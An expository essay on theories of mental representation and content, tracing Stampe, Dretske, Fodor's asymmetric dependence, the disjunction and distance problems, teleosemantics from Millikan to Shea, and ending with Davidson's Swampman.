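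Judy is only one of the photograph's causes, along with the sunlight and the camera. A mental state can have stranger causes, such as a blow to the head that makes someone think of a dog. Stampe excluded these by considering only what would cause the state under normal conditions. For example, a stump with twelve rings normally comes from a tree that lived for twelve years. In a terrible year a tree may fail to add a ring, so a stump with eleven rings can misrepresent the age of a tree that lived for twelve. This is a promising start on the problem of error.

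Fodor objected that it is unclear why normal conditions should fix what a state means in other conditions. Suppose only dogs trigger a certain brain state in good light, but both dogs and foxes trigger it in bad light. We could say the state always means "dog", and that people who see foxes at dusk get it wrong. But we could also say it means "dog" in good light and "dog or fox" in bad light, in which case they are right. To prefer the first interpretation, Stampe needs a reason to treat good light as special, and the reason can't be that the state's cause matches its meaning in good light.

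### Dretske's definition

Fred Dretske began with information. His 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* contains a definition that Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates and defends. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

Here, s is the thing at the source, F is a condition it might be in, and k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities there. A petrol gauge carries the information that there is some petrol left if the probability of that, given the reading, is 1. The second half of the definition excludes anything the receiver could already be certain of, so the gauge does not carry the information that petrol is petrol.

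Dretske's chess example shows the role of k, what the receiver already knows. Suppose someone tells you that your opponent's knight didn't move to a particular square. If you know that other pieces block all but one of the remaining squares, the message carries the information that the knight is on that one. For someone without that knowledge, it carries only the information that the knight isn't on the square mentioned. This makes information relative to a receiver, but Dretske thinks it remains objective, because once we specify what the receiver knows, the probabilities determine what information the message carries.

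Dretske's definition applies to one signal at a time and yields a statement, such as "there is some petrol left", instead of a number of bits. Mutual information, like Shannon's other quantities, is an average over everything a source might do, and Dretske remarks that no one can average the news that his grandmother has had a stroke with the news that his daughter is getting married.

Carrying information also requires a lawful connection. Suppose a thermometer in your room reads 22°C, and the room next door happens to be 22°C too. The thermometer carries information only about your room, because it would have shown the same reading if the other room had been colder. Dretske thinks this requirement gives information some of the intentionality that Brentano found in thoughts. For example, if every sphere in a factory happens to be plastic, a signal can carry the information that an object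 is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic.

But information in this sense is still a form of natural meaning, since a signal can't carry the information that s is F unless s is F. A signal also carries many pieces of information at once. For example, any signal that carries the information that a thing is square also carries the information that it is rectangular. The definition doesn't resolve the puzzle of the scoreboards either. If the radio link never fails, one board's display of heads makes it certain both that the coin landed heads and that the other board shows heads. Both connections are lawful, so the board carries both pieces of information.

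### Why the probability has to be 1

A probability of 1 is a strict requirement, and Dretske had three arguments for it, two of which concern where else the threshold could go. One is that any lower threshold would prevent us from combining information. With a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that a man is tall and the information that he is bald, each at 0.91, without carrying the information that he is tall and bald. Another is that there is no natural place for a lower threshold. If you draw a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that it's red before you look, and Dretske thinks you don't have the information either.

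His remaining argument concerns chains of information. Dretske accepts what he calls the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A, just as a perfect copy of a perfect copy keeps everything in the original.

To see what happens with a lower threshold, imagine seventy beacons along a coast. The first watchman lights his fire when he sees an enemy fleet, and each of the others lights his when he sees the previous beacon burning. They occasionally make mistakes. When any beacon burns, there is a probability of 0.99 that the one before it was burning, or, for the first beacon, that there was a fleet. If the mistakes are independent, the probability that an unbroken chain connects the last fire to a fleet is

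0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49

(The fleet might have come anyway on a night when a watchman made a mistake, but if fleets are rare this adds very little to the probability.) With a threshold of 0.9, every beacon carries the information that the previous one was burning. But the probability of a fleet is about 0.904 at the tenth beacon and about 0.895 at the eleventh, so the eleventh doesn't carry the information that a fleet has come, even though both watchmen are as reliable as the rest. By the seventieth, the alarm is slightly more likely to be false than true. The information is sure to survive any number of links only if the probability at each link is 1, because multiplying by 1 leaves the total unchanged.

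In *Probability and information*, a published comment on the précis, the philosopher Patrick Suppes says that Dretske drew the wrong conclusion. Suppes thinks we should expect information to decay along a chain in the real world, and that people plan for it. Physicists who count particles with a Geiger counter, for example, expect some false alarms and some misses. On Dretske's definition, a click from such a counter doesn't carry the information that a particle arrived, which Suppes considers absurd.

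The beacon example also supports Suppes. If a fleet comes on one night in a thousand, the last fire raises the probability of a fleet from 0.001 to about 0.49, and a town would be foolish to ignore it. *The Telephone Theorem*, a post about information at a distance, compares the world to the game in which players whisper a word along a line. A player who can't tell whether she heard "dish" or "fish" has lost only some of the information, but over a long enough line, whatever the players don't pass on perfectly more or less disappears. So Dretske is right that information doesn't survive a long series of imperfect links, but a theory of information also has to account for the partial information that players in the middle of the line still have. His definition can't, because it says that a signal either carries a piece of information or doesn't.

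Dretske answers the worry that nothing is ever certain by holding some things fixed. A voltmeter's spring could in principle turn as soft as putty, but nobody considers that possibility when asking what the needle shows. Dretske calls background facts like the spring's stiffness channel conditions, and sets the probability of their failing at zero. He compares information to emptiness. A refrigerator full of air can still be empty, because air isn't the sort of thing that counts.

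He admits that deciding what is stable enough to hold fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic, but replies that our ordinary concept of knowledge has the same feature. That may be a good defence of a theory of knowledge, but it is a weaker defence of a theory of meaning that is meant to do without interpreters, because somebody has to decide that a refrigerator's air doesn't count, and the same may be true of the putty.

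### Twin Earth

A thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam convinced many philosophers that content depends on causes outside the head. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound he called XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knows the chemistry, a man on Earth called Oscar and his double on Twin Earth both point at a lake and use the word "water". Apart from the H₂O or XYZ they contain, their brains are in the same state. Yet according to Putnam, Oscar is talking about H₂O and his double about XYZ.

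If that is right, the difference comes from the liquid each man has seen, drunk and learned the word from, not from anything inside him. (Saul Kripke similarly argued that a name refers to a person through a chain of speakers leading back to that person.) Dretske's theory gives the same result as long as XYZ isn't a real possibility on Earth. Oscar's thought can then carry the information that H₂O is present even though he couldn't tell H₂O from XYZ.

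Some philosophers think Putnam's verdict leaves out something the two men share. Each believes that the stuff in the lake is wet and good to drink, and each will go there when he is thirsty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Terence Horgan and John Tienson go further, arguing that two people with exactly the same experiences would share many thoughts whatever their surroundings, because what an experience is like depends only on what happens inside a person. Dretske and Michael Tye deny this, since they hold that what an experience is like depends on what it represents, which in turn depends on the environment. The Twin Earth example can't settle that dispute, because it supports only the claim that some content, including what words like "water" refer to, varies with upstream causes while the brain stays the same.

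### Cow, or horse on a dark night

On the simplest causal theory, a symbol means whatever causes it. Suppose a mental symbol is a pattern of brain activity that cows usually trigger, but that horses also trigger on dark nights. The symbol should then mean "cow or horse on a dark night", so a person who applies it to a horse on a dark night isn't mistaken. But we want to say that it means "cow" and that the person is mistaken. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement with "or" in it. Fodor gave it its best-known form.

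Dretske's definition makes the problem worse because it requires a probability of 1. Suppose cows cause 95 of every 100 occurrences of "cow" and horses in the dark cause the other five. Given the symbol, the probability of a cow is only 0.95, but the probability of either a cow or a horse in the dark is 1. So the symbol carries the information that there is a cow or a horse in the dark, not the information that there is a cow.

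Dretske tried to solve this by looking at how people learn. When parents teach a child what a bird is, they show her clear examples and correct her mistakes, and her brain develops a structure that responds to the information that something is a bird. Other things can later set off the same structure. If she sees an aeroplane and says "bird", she is wrong, because the structure developed in response to birds. Dretske compares the structure to the blue ink on a map, which means water because mapmakers use it to carry that information, even when a careless mapmaker puts a lake in the wrong place.

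He also has a good answer to a related puzzle. All water contains oxygen, so any signal that carries the information that something is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen. Yet a child who has learned "water" still hasn't learned "oxygen". We can check this by showing her rust, which contains oxygen but doesn't get the response. What she has learned depends on which properties of the samples made her respond.

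Fodor objected that there is no principled point at which learning stops, since children use words both rightly and wrongly for years. He also argued that a horse seen on a dark night during the lessons would have triggered "cow" too, so what the child learned could just as well be "cow or horse on a dark night". A defender can reply that the teacher would have corrected the child, but this explains the symbol's meaning by the teacher's intentions, which already have content. The reply also doesn't cover the many animals that learn without a teacher.

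Fodor's own solution relies on how the causal connections depend on one another. A horse on a dark night triggers "cow" only because it looks like a cow and cows trigger "cow". If cows stopped triggering the symbol, horses would stop too. But if horses stopped triggering it, perhaps because the person bought a better torch, cows would carry on as before. He calls this asymmetric dependence. In full, "X" means X if

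- it is a law that Xs cause "X"s;
- whenever other things cause "X"s, their doing so depends on Xs doing so, but not the other way round; and
- this dependence holds at a single time and isn't just a matter of which connection came first.

The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation isn't a thought about food. Once the dog has learned the connection, the bell might keep making it salivate for a while even if food no longer did.

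The theory also has a way to address some thoughts about things that don't exist. Bunyips, the water monsters of Australian folklore, have never caused anyone to think of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor replies that the laws concern properties, not individual animals. If there were bunyips, they would cause "bunyip" thoughts, and the ability of other things to cause those thoughts would depend on that. This doesn't help with the child's letter to Santa Claus, because Santa is supposed to be one particular man, not a property. A causal theorist could instead say that the child's idea of Santa combines simpler ideas, such as a man, a beard and the delivery of presents, each of which has ordinary causes.

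A more serious objection is that some causes of the symbol don't depend on cows. "Cow" is a physical event in the brain, so a well-placed electrode could presumably produce it even if cows couldn't. The second condition would then fail, and "cow" wouldn't mean cow. Things that a person can't tell apart are also a problem. People once used "jade" for two minerals they couldn't distinguish, jadeite and nephrite. Anything that stopped jadeite from triggering "jade" would have stopped nephrite too, and vice versa, so neither connection is the basic one.

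Critics also ask why the dependence should hold at all. Fodor wants it to account for the symbol's meaning, so he would need to explain it without mentioning what the symbol means. That rules out the natural explanation, which is that people mistake horses for cows and so apply the symbol that means "cow". Visual similarity might explain the dependence for horses, but it is much harder to see what would explain it for all the other things that make people think of cows, such as the question "What animal says moo?"

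Robert Rupert's best test theory, from 1999, counts actual encounters instead of appealing to laws. It applies only to natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances, and holds that a symbol means the kind that triggers it in the largest share of encounters. Suppose that over someone's life, one kind triggers a symbol in four of six encounters, another in all three, and a third in one of four. The symbol means the second kind, although the first triggered it more times. Horses rarely trigger "cow", because most encounters with horses happen in decent light. Horses on dark nights might trigger it at a higher rate, but "horse on a dark night" isn't a natural kind. The theory has trouble with questions, though. A city child may think of pigs every time someone asks her which animal goes "oink", but only sometimes when she sees a pig. If questions count as a kind, her symbol for pigs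 would mean the question.

Philosophers haven't agreed on a solution. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on a philosophy of mind blog, describes a conversation in which three philosophers connected with Rutgers University told the blogger that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. He thought that these theories had still made important progress. That seems fair, since each excludes some unwanted causes that a simple causal theory would allow.

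### Which link in the chain?

Horses and cows trigger the symbol "cow" on different occasions, but the symbol also has several causes on any single occasion. When someone sees a cow, light from the cow forms an image on her retina, the image sets off signals in the optic nerve, and the signals trigger "cow". The distance problem is to explain why the symbol means the cow rather than the image, when every stage is a cause of the symbol.

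Dretske's theory allows all of these answers. In his example, a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing and therefore, by the xerox principle, the information that someone is pressing the button. Because the principle preserves information along the causal chain, we can't use it to choose one link as what the sound is about.

Fodor's theory can even give a symbol the wrong meaning. Suppose, unrealistically, that cows trigger "cow" through just one type of retinal image. If cows changed their appearance, they would no longer trigger the symbol, but the image still would. If the image stopped triggering the symbol, cows would stop too. The symbol's connection with cows therefore depends on its connection with the image, and by Fodor's rule the symbol means the image. In reality, we detect cows through countless different sights, sounds and smells, so no single image is essential.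 But there is also no single connection on which all the others depend, so the theory may give the symbol no meaning at all.

The sights and sounds have little in common physically, but they all come from cows, so a better answer may be that the symbol means cows. But a critic can still propose that it means "any one of these images, sounds or smells", which is the disjunction problem again.

Ramana Kumar, a researcher in AI safety, uses his laptop's battery indicator, which reads 84%, to examine the distance problem. The reading means that the lights in the screen are forming the shape "84%". It also means that a function in the software received the number 84, and that the battery's monitoring system calculated that number from measurements stored in its memory. Its most distant meaning is that the battery is about 84% charged. Kumar accepts that the reading normally means all of these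 things. The nearer meanings are usually more robust because the connection can break in fewer places.

Suppose a laptop's battery holds 5,000 milliamp-hours when full, and the laptop has drawn 400 milliamps for two hours since the last full charge. It has used 800 milliamp-hours, which leaves 4,200, or 84%. If a faulty current meter registers only 300 milliamps throughout, the software will calculate that 4,400 are left, and the screen will show 88%. This reading is wrong only about the charge, since it correctly reflects the number the software received and the result of the calculation.

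Kumar answers the distance problem by arguing that some systems work to keep one of these connections stable, which he calls reference maintenance. Engineers design the monitoring system to compensate for noise, drift and bad calibration, for example by resetting its estimate when the battery is full. These corrections change the stored numbers, and therefore the reading on the screen, to keep it in line with the charge. If the reading were only about the stored number, there would be nothing to correct, because the screen would match that number anyway.

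This improves on theories that consider only the chain of causes, because it gives a reason to choose a distant cause over a near one. It can also distinguish between distant causes that usually go together. For example, Kumar remarks that he really wants to know when his laptop will turn off, but a full charge lasts for less time as a battery ages. If the system keeps updating its estimate of a full charge as this happens, the reading continues to match the percentage of charge left rather than the number of hours left.

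A tree does nothing comparable for its rings. If the pine grew no ring in 1590, someone counting inwards from the bark would date the narrow ring of 1580 to 1581, and nothing in the trunk would correct the error. Researchers correct it by matching the sequence against other wood. So on Kumar's view, the researchers, not the tree, do the compensating work that ties the ring to a particular year.

It is hard to say what makes a change in a reading a correction, because a fault that regularly pushed a laptop's battery reading away from the true charge would also be a stable mechanism with its own causal history. For the laptop, we can point to what the designers wanted. Kumar thinks evolved systems can also maintain reference, without explicit intentions. But nobody designed a frog's brain to track flies, so something else must make one of its adjustments a correction, perhaps what the adjustment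 does for the frog.

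## What do a pattern's effects add, and how can it be wrong?

Stampe, Fodor and the early Dretske all looked among a pattern's causes for the thing it is about. Another group of theories starts with the pattern's effects on whoever or whatever receives it.

### Differences that make a difference

The saying that information is a difference that makes a difference comes from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who used it in a 1970 lecture. Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, had a nearly identical saying about distinctions. Bateson was struck by how little the size of an effect can depend on the energy of its cause. If you kick a stone, it moves with energy from your foot, but if you kick a dog, it runs on energy from its food. A letter you never write has no energy, but it can still bring an angry reply from someone who was expecting it.

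MacKay built a theory of meaning on this idea. A receiver has many possible states of readiness, which determine what it would do if various things happened. A message's meaning is the selection it makes among those states. Suppose a friend tells a hiker that a bridge up the valley has collapsed. She walks on as before, but gets tired and goes home before she reaches the fork where the message would have led her to take the other path. The message changed only what she would have done at the fork. So a theory of this kind has to include the effects a pattern would have, as SelfAwarePatterns' formula does.

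The psychiatrist Anthony Reading proposed that information is meaningful when a receiver detects it and changes as a result, and that the change determines the meaning. On this view, a red traffic light means that you should stop because it gets drivers to stop. Reading also believes that meaning exists only in conscious human minds, so a honey bee's dance is meaningful to a person who notices its effects but not to the bees. This is hard to reconcile with his definition, because the bees fly to the food whether or not anyone is watching. If effects determine meaning, a human observer can only discover the meaning the dance already has.

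The evolutionary biologist David Haig defines meaning as the interpreter's response. An interpreter starts out uncertain about the world and undecided about what to do. Information is the removal of that uncertainty through observation, and meaning is the removal of that indecision through choosing an action. One interpreter's meaning can then be another's information. For example, a translator's Chinese version of Darwin's *Origin of Species* is her response to the English text, and Chinese readers then interpret her version.

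Haig thinks there is no need to decide which of several responses is the true meaning. That is consistent, but it implies that if a man misreads a sign forbidding swimming and jumps in, the sign means "jump in" for him, because that is how he responded to it. Ordinarily we'd say he got the meaning wrong.

### Meaning as a role in thought

Conceptual role semantics, which the philosophers Gilbert Harman and Ned Block defended in the 1980s, applies a similar idea to thoughts. It holds that a mental symbol's meaning depends on its role in thinking, which includes what leads a person to use it, what she infers from it and what she does as a result. For example, a symbol means "and" if someone who accepts two sentences is ready to join them with it, and someone who accepts the joined sentence is ready to accept each part. Theories based only on causes explain little about this symbol's meaning,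 because "and" doesn't refer to anything in the world that could cause the symbol.

Roles also explain how a woman can wonder about the man at the door without wondering about the postman, even though they are the same man. He caused both thoughts, but only the thought about the postman makes her expect letters.

A thought's role inside the head doesn't settle what the thought refers to. Oscar and his double on Twin Earth make the same inferences with the word "water", but if Putnam is right, they are talking about different liquids. Block divided meaning into two factors, an internal role and a relation to the world. Harman instead extended the role into the world to include the things a person perceives and acts on.

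Mistakes are a problem for both of them. Suppose Ana always infers from "that's a spider" to "that's an insect". If all her inferences contribute to the meaning, then she means a kind of insect by "spider", and she hasn't made a mistake about spiders. If only her correct inferences contribute, we need to know what makes them correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) points out, if a thing's causal role is made up of its actual dispositions, it can't malfunction, because it can't have the role of doing something that it isn't disposed to do.

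### Sticks and poisons

A stick in the spokes reliably throws a cyclist over the handlebars, and arsenic reliably makes people ill. Neither means anything, so reliable effects can't be enough for meaning.

Reading could reply that the cyclist doesn't detect the stick in the relevant sense, and that the stick's effect doesn't draw on the cyclist's own energy. But some poisons meet both conditions. Strychnine binds to receptors in the spinal cord, and the victim's own muscles supply the energy for the convulsions. A better reply is that the receptors' function is to respond to glycine, a chemical that nerve cells use to restrain one another, and strychnine merely blocks that response. This seems right, but it relies on the receptors' function, which we can't determine from their effects alone.

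Causes alone or effects alone also can't explain error. Suppose shower steam sometimes sets off a smoke alarm. If the alarm's meaning depends only on its causes, it means "smoke or steam", so it isn't wrong when steam sets it off. This is the disjunction problem again. If its meaning depends only on its effects, and the residents have learned to ignore it, it means "carry on as you were". Combining causes and effects isn't enough by itself, because a complete record of what sets off the alarm and what people do next would include the steam and the ignored alarms along with the fires and evacuations, but nothing in it would mark any of them as mistakes.

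### What a thing is for

Function is supposed to provide the missing standard. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but natural selection favoured hearts because they pump, so pumping is what they are for. According to the etiological theory of function, which most of the philosophers in this debate accept, an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped their owners reproduce and so spread the genes for it. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) emphasizes this history rather than what an organ is disposed to do now. A heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we can call it defective.

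If the alarm is for detecting smoke, it is wrong whenever steam sets it off, however often that happens. Function can also distinguish between two causes that always operate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mercury thermometer, whose column depends on air pressure as well as temperature. We could in principle use the same tube as a pressure gauge, so its causes alone don't determine which of the two it measures.

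But the alarm's function comes from its designers, whose plans already have content. To explain how anything comes to have content in the first place, a theory needs functions that don't come from anyone's plans. Natural selection can provide some of them, but it can't have given anyone's brain the function of detecting skyscrapers, so most of these theories also allow functions that come from learning. *A Bet With Peacocke* (Millikan 2021) argues that even a new item can have a function that depends on evolutionary history. For example, a chameleon may sit on a pattern that no chameleon has ever met. The mechanism that colours its skin has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on, so the new colouring has the function of matching this pattern.

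Function provides a modest standard. Saying that a heart is for pumping describes its history, and a heart that fails to pump hasn't violated any duty. Some philosophers prefer Robert Cummins's theory, which identifies a part's function with its contribution to what the whole system does. This theory doesn't depend on the part's history, but critics object that a broken part makes no contribution, so it's unclear how it could be failing at its function.

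### Producers and consumers

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for different predators. They run into the trees when they hear a leopard call, look up when they hear an eagle call, and look down when they hear a snake call. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), the philosopher David Papineau argues that these responses determine what the calls represent. Each call is true when the listeners' response would help them survive. Running up a tree is a good way to escape a leopard, so the first call is about leopards.

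In Millikan's analysis, every representation stands between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which uses it to guide its own behaviour. Her favourite example is the honey bee. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and runs in a straight line across the comb, waggling, then circles back and repeats the run. The angle between the run and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, and the run is longer when the food is farther away. Suppose each second of waggling in one hive corresponds to a kilometre. A two-second run at 40° to the right of the vertical then corresponds to nectar two kilometres away, 40° to the right of the sun.

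Millikan works out what the dance means by first asking what its consumers' response is for. The consumers are the bees that follow the dance and fly out, and their flight is for collecting nectar. She then asks how such flights succeeded in the past, on the occasions that helped bees survive. The bees flew in the direction and for the distance that matched the dance, and found nectar there. For flights to succeed in the same way, dances have to correspond to the positions of nectar according to a general rule. The content of a dance is the position that the rule assigns to it, even if no bee has ever danced at that angle and length.

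Suppose a farmer mows the meadow while the bee is flying home. The bee's dance is then false, even though the bee did nothing wrong and its followers flew where they should have. Whether a dance is true depends only on whether the condition that past flights needed for success holds this time, so a dance can be false even when all its causes and effects are usual.

Millikan's theory also allows a signal to be false most of the time. Beavers slap the water with their tails when something alarms them, and other beavers dive. Suppose a beaver loses one unit of energy by diving, and the equivalent of a thousand by staying on the surface when there is real danger. If the probability of danger is p, a beaver that stays loses 1000p units on average, so diving is better whenever p is greater than 0.001. If only one splash in fifty is a response to real danger, a beaver loses 20 units on average by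 staying and one by diving. Natural selection would preserve a signal like this, and it would mean danger, because danger is what makes the dive worthwhile. Dretske's 1981 definition required a probability of 1, so under that definition the splash doesn't carry the information that there is danger.

Looking at consumers also helps with the distance problem. Light from an insect and an image on the retina both cause a frog's visual signal, but neither feeds the frog. If the signal guides an action that is for getting food, the signal needs to correspond to the food.

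However, the frog's ancestors also needed oxygen, gravity and the absence of a crow waiting to eat them, and the signal surely doesn't mean "food, with oxygen, and no crow nearby". One can exclude oxygen and gravity because they are present whether or not the signal occurs. Millikan excludes the crow by saying that the frog's visual system can't have the function of producing signals that correspond to crow-free food, because nothing that reaches the frog's eyes carries that information. This may be a good answer, but it relies on what the producer can detect, so the consumer alone no longer determines the content.

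### A cause that explains an effect

In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske connected the two directions. Ludwig's *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993) sets out the theory before criticising it. The theory starts by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. When a room gets cold and the thermostat turns on the heater, the drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The person who wired the thermostat to the heater, rather than to the washing machine, provided the structuring cause. Dretske's later summary, *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), gives the example of a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, but the hardware and the program explain why a cursor moves at all.

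Dretske thinks that meaning is part of what explains structure. Suppose a rat is in a cage with a bar that delivers food only when a light is on. Let F be the light being on, C the state of the rat's brain when it sees the light, and M the rat's pressing of the bar. At first C indicates F but has no particular connection with M. The rat presses the bar at random, 20 times with the light on and 20 times with it off, and gets food from all the presses that accompany C and none of the others. These rewards build a link in the rat's brain, so that C starts to cause M.

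Compare another brain state, D, which comes and goes half the time regardless of the light. About 10 of the 20 presses that accompany D bring food, and so do about 10 of the 20 presses without it. The rewards give D no advantage, so D doesn't acquire control of the bar. C acquired it because it was correlated with the light. In Dretske's theory

C represents F if and only if C came to cause some movement because C indicated F.

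SelfAwarePatterns left the relation between a pattern's past and its future unspecified, and this is the most exact version of it. C depends on the light, the movement depends on C, and the first dependency explains the second. If C had indicated something that made no difference to the food, the rat wouldn't have learned to press the bar in response to C. After the training, a flash of sunlight or an electrode may produce C when the light is off. C then misrepresents, because it still has the function of indicating the light, which it got from the way it came to control the movement.

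Applying the relation to earlier examples gives sensible results. Strychnine causes convulsions, but it didn't come to cause them because of anything it indicates. A superstitious farmer may plant less after seeing a narrow tree ring, but the ring doesn't indicate next year's harvest. The researcher who dates a drought from a narrow ring learned to do so because narrow rings do go with dry years. Before anyone had learned this, the ring of 1580 indicated a drought, but by Dretske's test it didn't represent one. It had no function of indicating anything, so it couldn't be wrong.

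It is less clear what C represents. Dretske himself raised this problem, using the example of marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the Earth's magnetic field points downwards as well as north, so the magnets guide the bacteria down into the low-oxygen mud where they can live. A bar magnet held above them can draw them up to their deaths. This looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

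Dretske's solution was to require learning. An animal that can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing has no fixed list of signs for its internal state to represent, and all the signs have that distant thing in common. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports Barry Loewer's objection that learning stops when the animal dies, and by then there is a complete list of the signs it learned. Dretske could include signs the animal might have learned, but then he has to say which possible learning counts, and presumably it must be learning about the same distant thing.

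Dretske also wanted to show that the content of our beliefs explains what we do, and Ludwig has two objections to this. One is that a belief isn't tied to any one behaviour. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want, so a state that came to cause one type of movement isn't much like a belief.

Ludwig also objects that C's content can't be the reason C came to cause M, because C acquires that content by coming to cause M. The real reason is that C used to indicate F. This is a serious problem for Dretske's account of why people act, but a less serious one for his account of meaning, because a state's history might determine what it means even if that meaning explains nothing further.

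The objection about beliefs matters more for meaning. Papineau's theory is better suited to beliefs because it considers them together with desires. A desire's content is the result it has the function of producing, and a belief's content is the condition that guarantees the success of actions based on it. If my desire for food and some belief send me to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge. But the trip's success also depends on my beliefs about where the fridge is, and on facts such as gravity that I may have no beliefs about. Papineau deals with the other beliefs by comparing the different sets of beliefs in which each one occurs, but the background facts remain a problem.

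Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, although parts of the failure point towards a better theory. Beavers that dive at a splash illustrate one difficulty. If indication requires a probability of 1, a splash's indicating danger could never be the reason an animal learns or evolves to dive. A weaker definition, on which C indicates F if it makes F more likely, would cover the beavers and preserve the form of Dretske's relation.

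### Do consumers need information?

Nicholas Shea thinks that consumer theories need something like Dretske's first dependency. Scientists often explain an action's success by saying that a true representation caused it. In the abstract of his 2007 paper *Consumers Need Information*, Shea argues that the standard consumer theory can't justify such explanations for simple organisms. On that theory, a signal's content is roughly the condition under which the consumer's response succeeds, so saying that the response succeeded because the signal was true just means that it succeeded because the condition for its success was met.

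Millikan's defenders can point out that the condition is specific. If bees fly two kilometres and find nectar, the presence of nectar at that distance helps explain their success. But it doesn't explain why the flight matched the nectar's location, or why the two match so often. We need to know that the dance carried information about where the nectar was to explain that.

We can see the difference with an animal whose brain sends a signal at random moments, and which turns over a stone whenever it gets the signal. If there is food under one stone in five, the habit may be useful enough for selection to preserve it. The response succeeds only when there is food, so a theory that considers only consumers seems to give the signal the content "food under this stone". Yet there is food one time in five with or without the signal, so the mutual information between the signal and food is zero.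 Shea would also require the signal to carry information about the condition it represents. Millikan has moved in a similar direction in her later work, and now holds that a representation produced in the normal way always carries some natural information about its content.

In his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea no longer requires a separate producer and consumer, since in a brain the two may be impossible to tell apart. A system has representations, on his view, if

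- it achieves some outcome robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and in different conditions;
- selection, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised that outcome; and
- its internal states achieve the outcome by standing in useful relations to the world.

A state's relation to the world may be a correlation or a matching structure. For example, certain cells in a rat's brain are active in particular places. If the connections between the cells mirror the distances between the places, the rat can use them to plan a short cut. The theory offers a more general way than Dretske's for the two dependencies to fit together. The states' relations to the world explain how the system achieves an outcome, and the outcome's past benefits explain why the system still achieves it.

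Shea's first requirement, robustness, excludes some very simple cases, but not many. A flower that closes only when the temperature drops fails it, and so has no representations. If the flower also closes when the light fades, it barely meets the requirement. Critics such as Michael Rescorla think this makes representation too common, and that a botanist could explain the flower just as well without appealing to representation. A defender might accept that representation comes in degrees and begins somewhere near such a flower.

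### Fly, food or dark spot?

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. Most of these are flies, but it will also snap at a pellet that someone tosses past it. The signal in its visual system could therefore mean "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing." Fodor imagined a pond where every small, dark, moving thing is a fly and every fly is a small, dark, moving thing. Snapping at either would have been equally good for the frog's ancestors there, so he thought natural selection couldn't make the signal mean one rather than the other.

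Another difficulty, which arises whether or not the two go together, is that selection favours a whole series of effects. Suppose a change in antelopes' haemoglobin lets them absorb more oxygen, so they can graze on better grass at higher altitudes, and so have more offspring. Each of these steps helps the change to spread. Similarly, the frog's detector responded to dark spots, and this helped the frog catch flies, which fed it.

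Different theories choose different links in this series. For Millikan the signal means frog food, since that is what the tongue's movement needs to succeed. Karen Neander considers what the visual system has the function of responding to, and a frog's eyes can't respond to nutritional value. On her theory it means something small, dark and moving. She avoids the distance problem by saying that the frog's ancestors benefited from responding to light on the retina only as a means of responding to the object. Manolo Martínez proposes that the content is the natural kind that explains why these properties usually occur together, which gives something like "fly". The theories disagree about when the frog is mistaken:

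| Theory | Content of the signal | Tossed pellet | Edible beetle | Experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | frog food | mistaken | correct | mistaken |
| Neander | small, dark, moving thing | correct | correct | mistaken |
| Martínez | fly | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |

Frogs with a certain kind of brain damage do snap at an experimenter's hand, so even Neander's frog can be wrong.

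Paul Pietroski tried to settle the matter with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu, which are colour-blind. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see something red. They enjoy this state, so each morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf around. But these kimu may never have seen a snorf, and if someone plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf, they will run towards it. Pietroski thinks the state obviously means red.

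Millikan accepts the result Pietroski finds absurd. She argues that a state doesn't have to represent what triggers it, since a tortoise can see something as food even though it can't see that the food is nutritious. Neander would agree with Pietroski about the kimu. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her argument that contents like "small, dark and moving" are also the ones scientists need to explain how a frog's vision works.

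Both answers seem to be partly right. The frog's signal depends on dark spots, the tongue's movement succeeds only when it catches food, and the signal controls the tongue because dark spots are usually food. Dretske's relation includes all of this and gives no reason to pick one part as the content. Bergman proposes that we accept that the content is indeterminate, roughly as it is vague how many hairs a bald man can have. He thinks human beliefs needn't be indeterminate in this way. That is plausible if richer behaviour narrows down the possible contents, as it does for an animal that learns to spit out pellets and stops snapping at them.

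### A man with no history

Every theory that derives functions from history has trouble with Swampman, a duplicate of a person that lightning assembles by accident in a swamp. The philosopher Donald Davidson introduced the example in 1987, imagining a duplicate of himself. Swampman would go home, greet Davidson's friends by name and discuss philosophy. But his parts have no history of selection or learning, so on the etiological theory they have no functions, and his brain states have no content that could be right or wrong.

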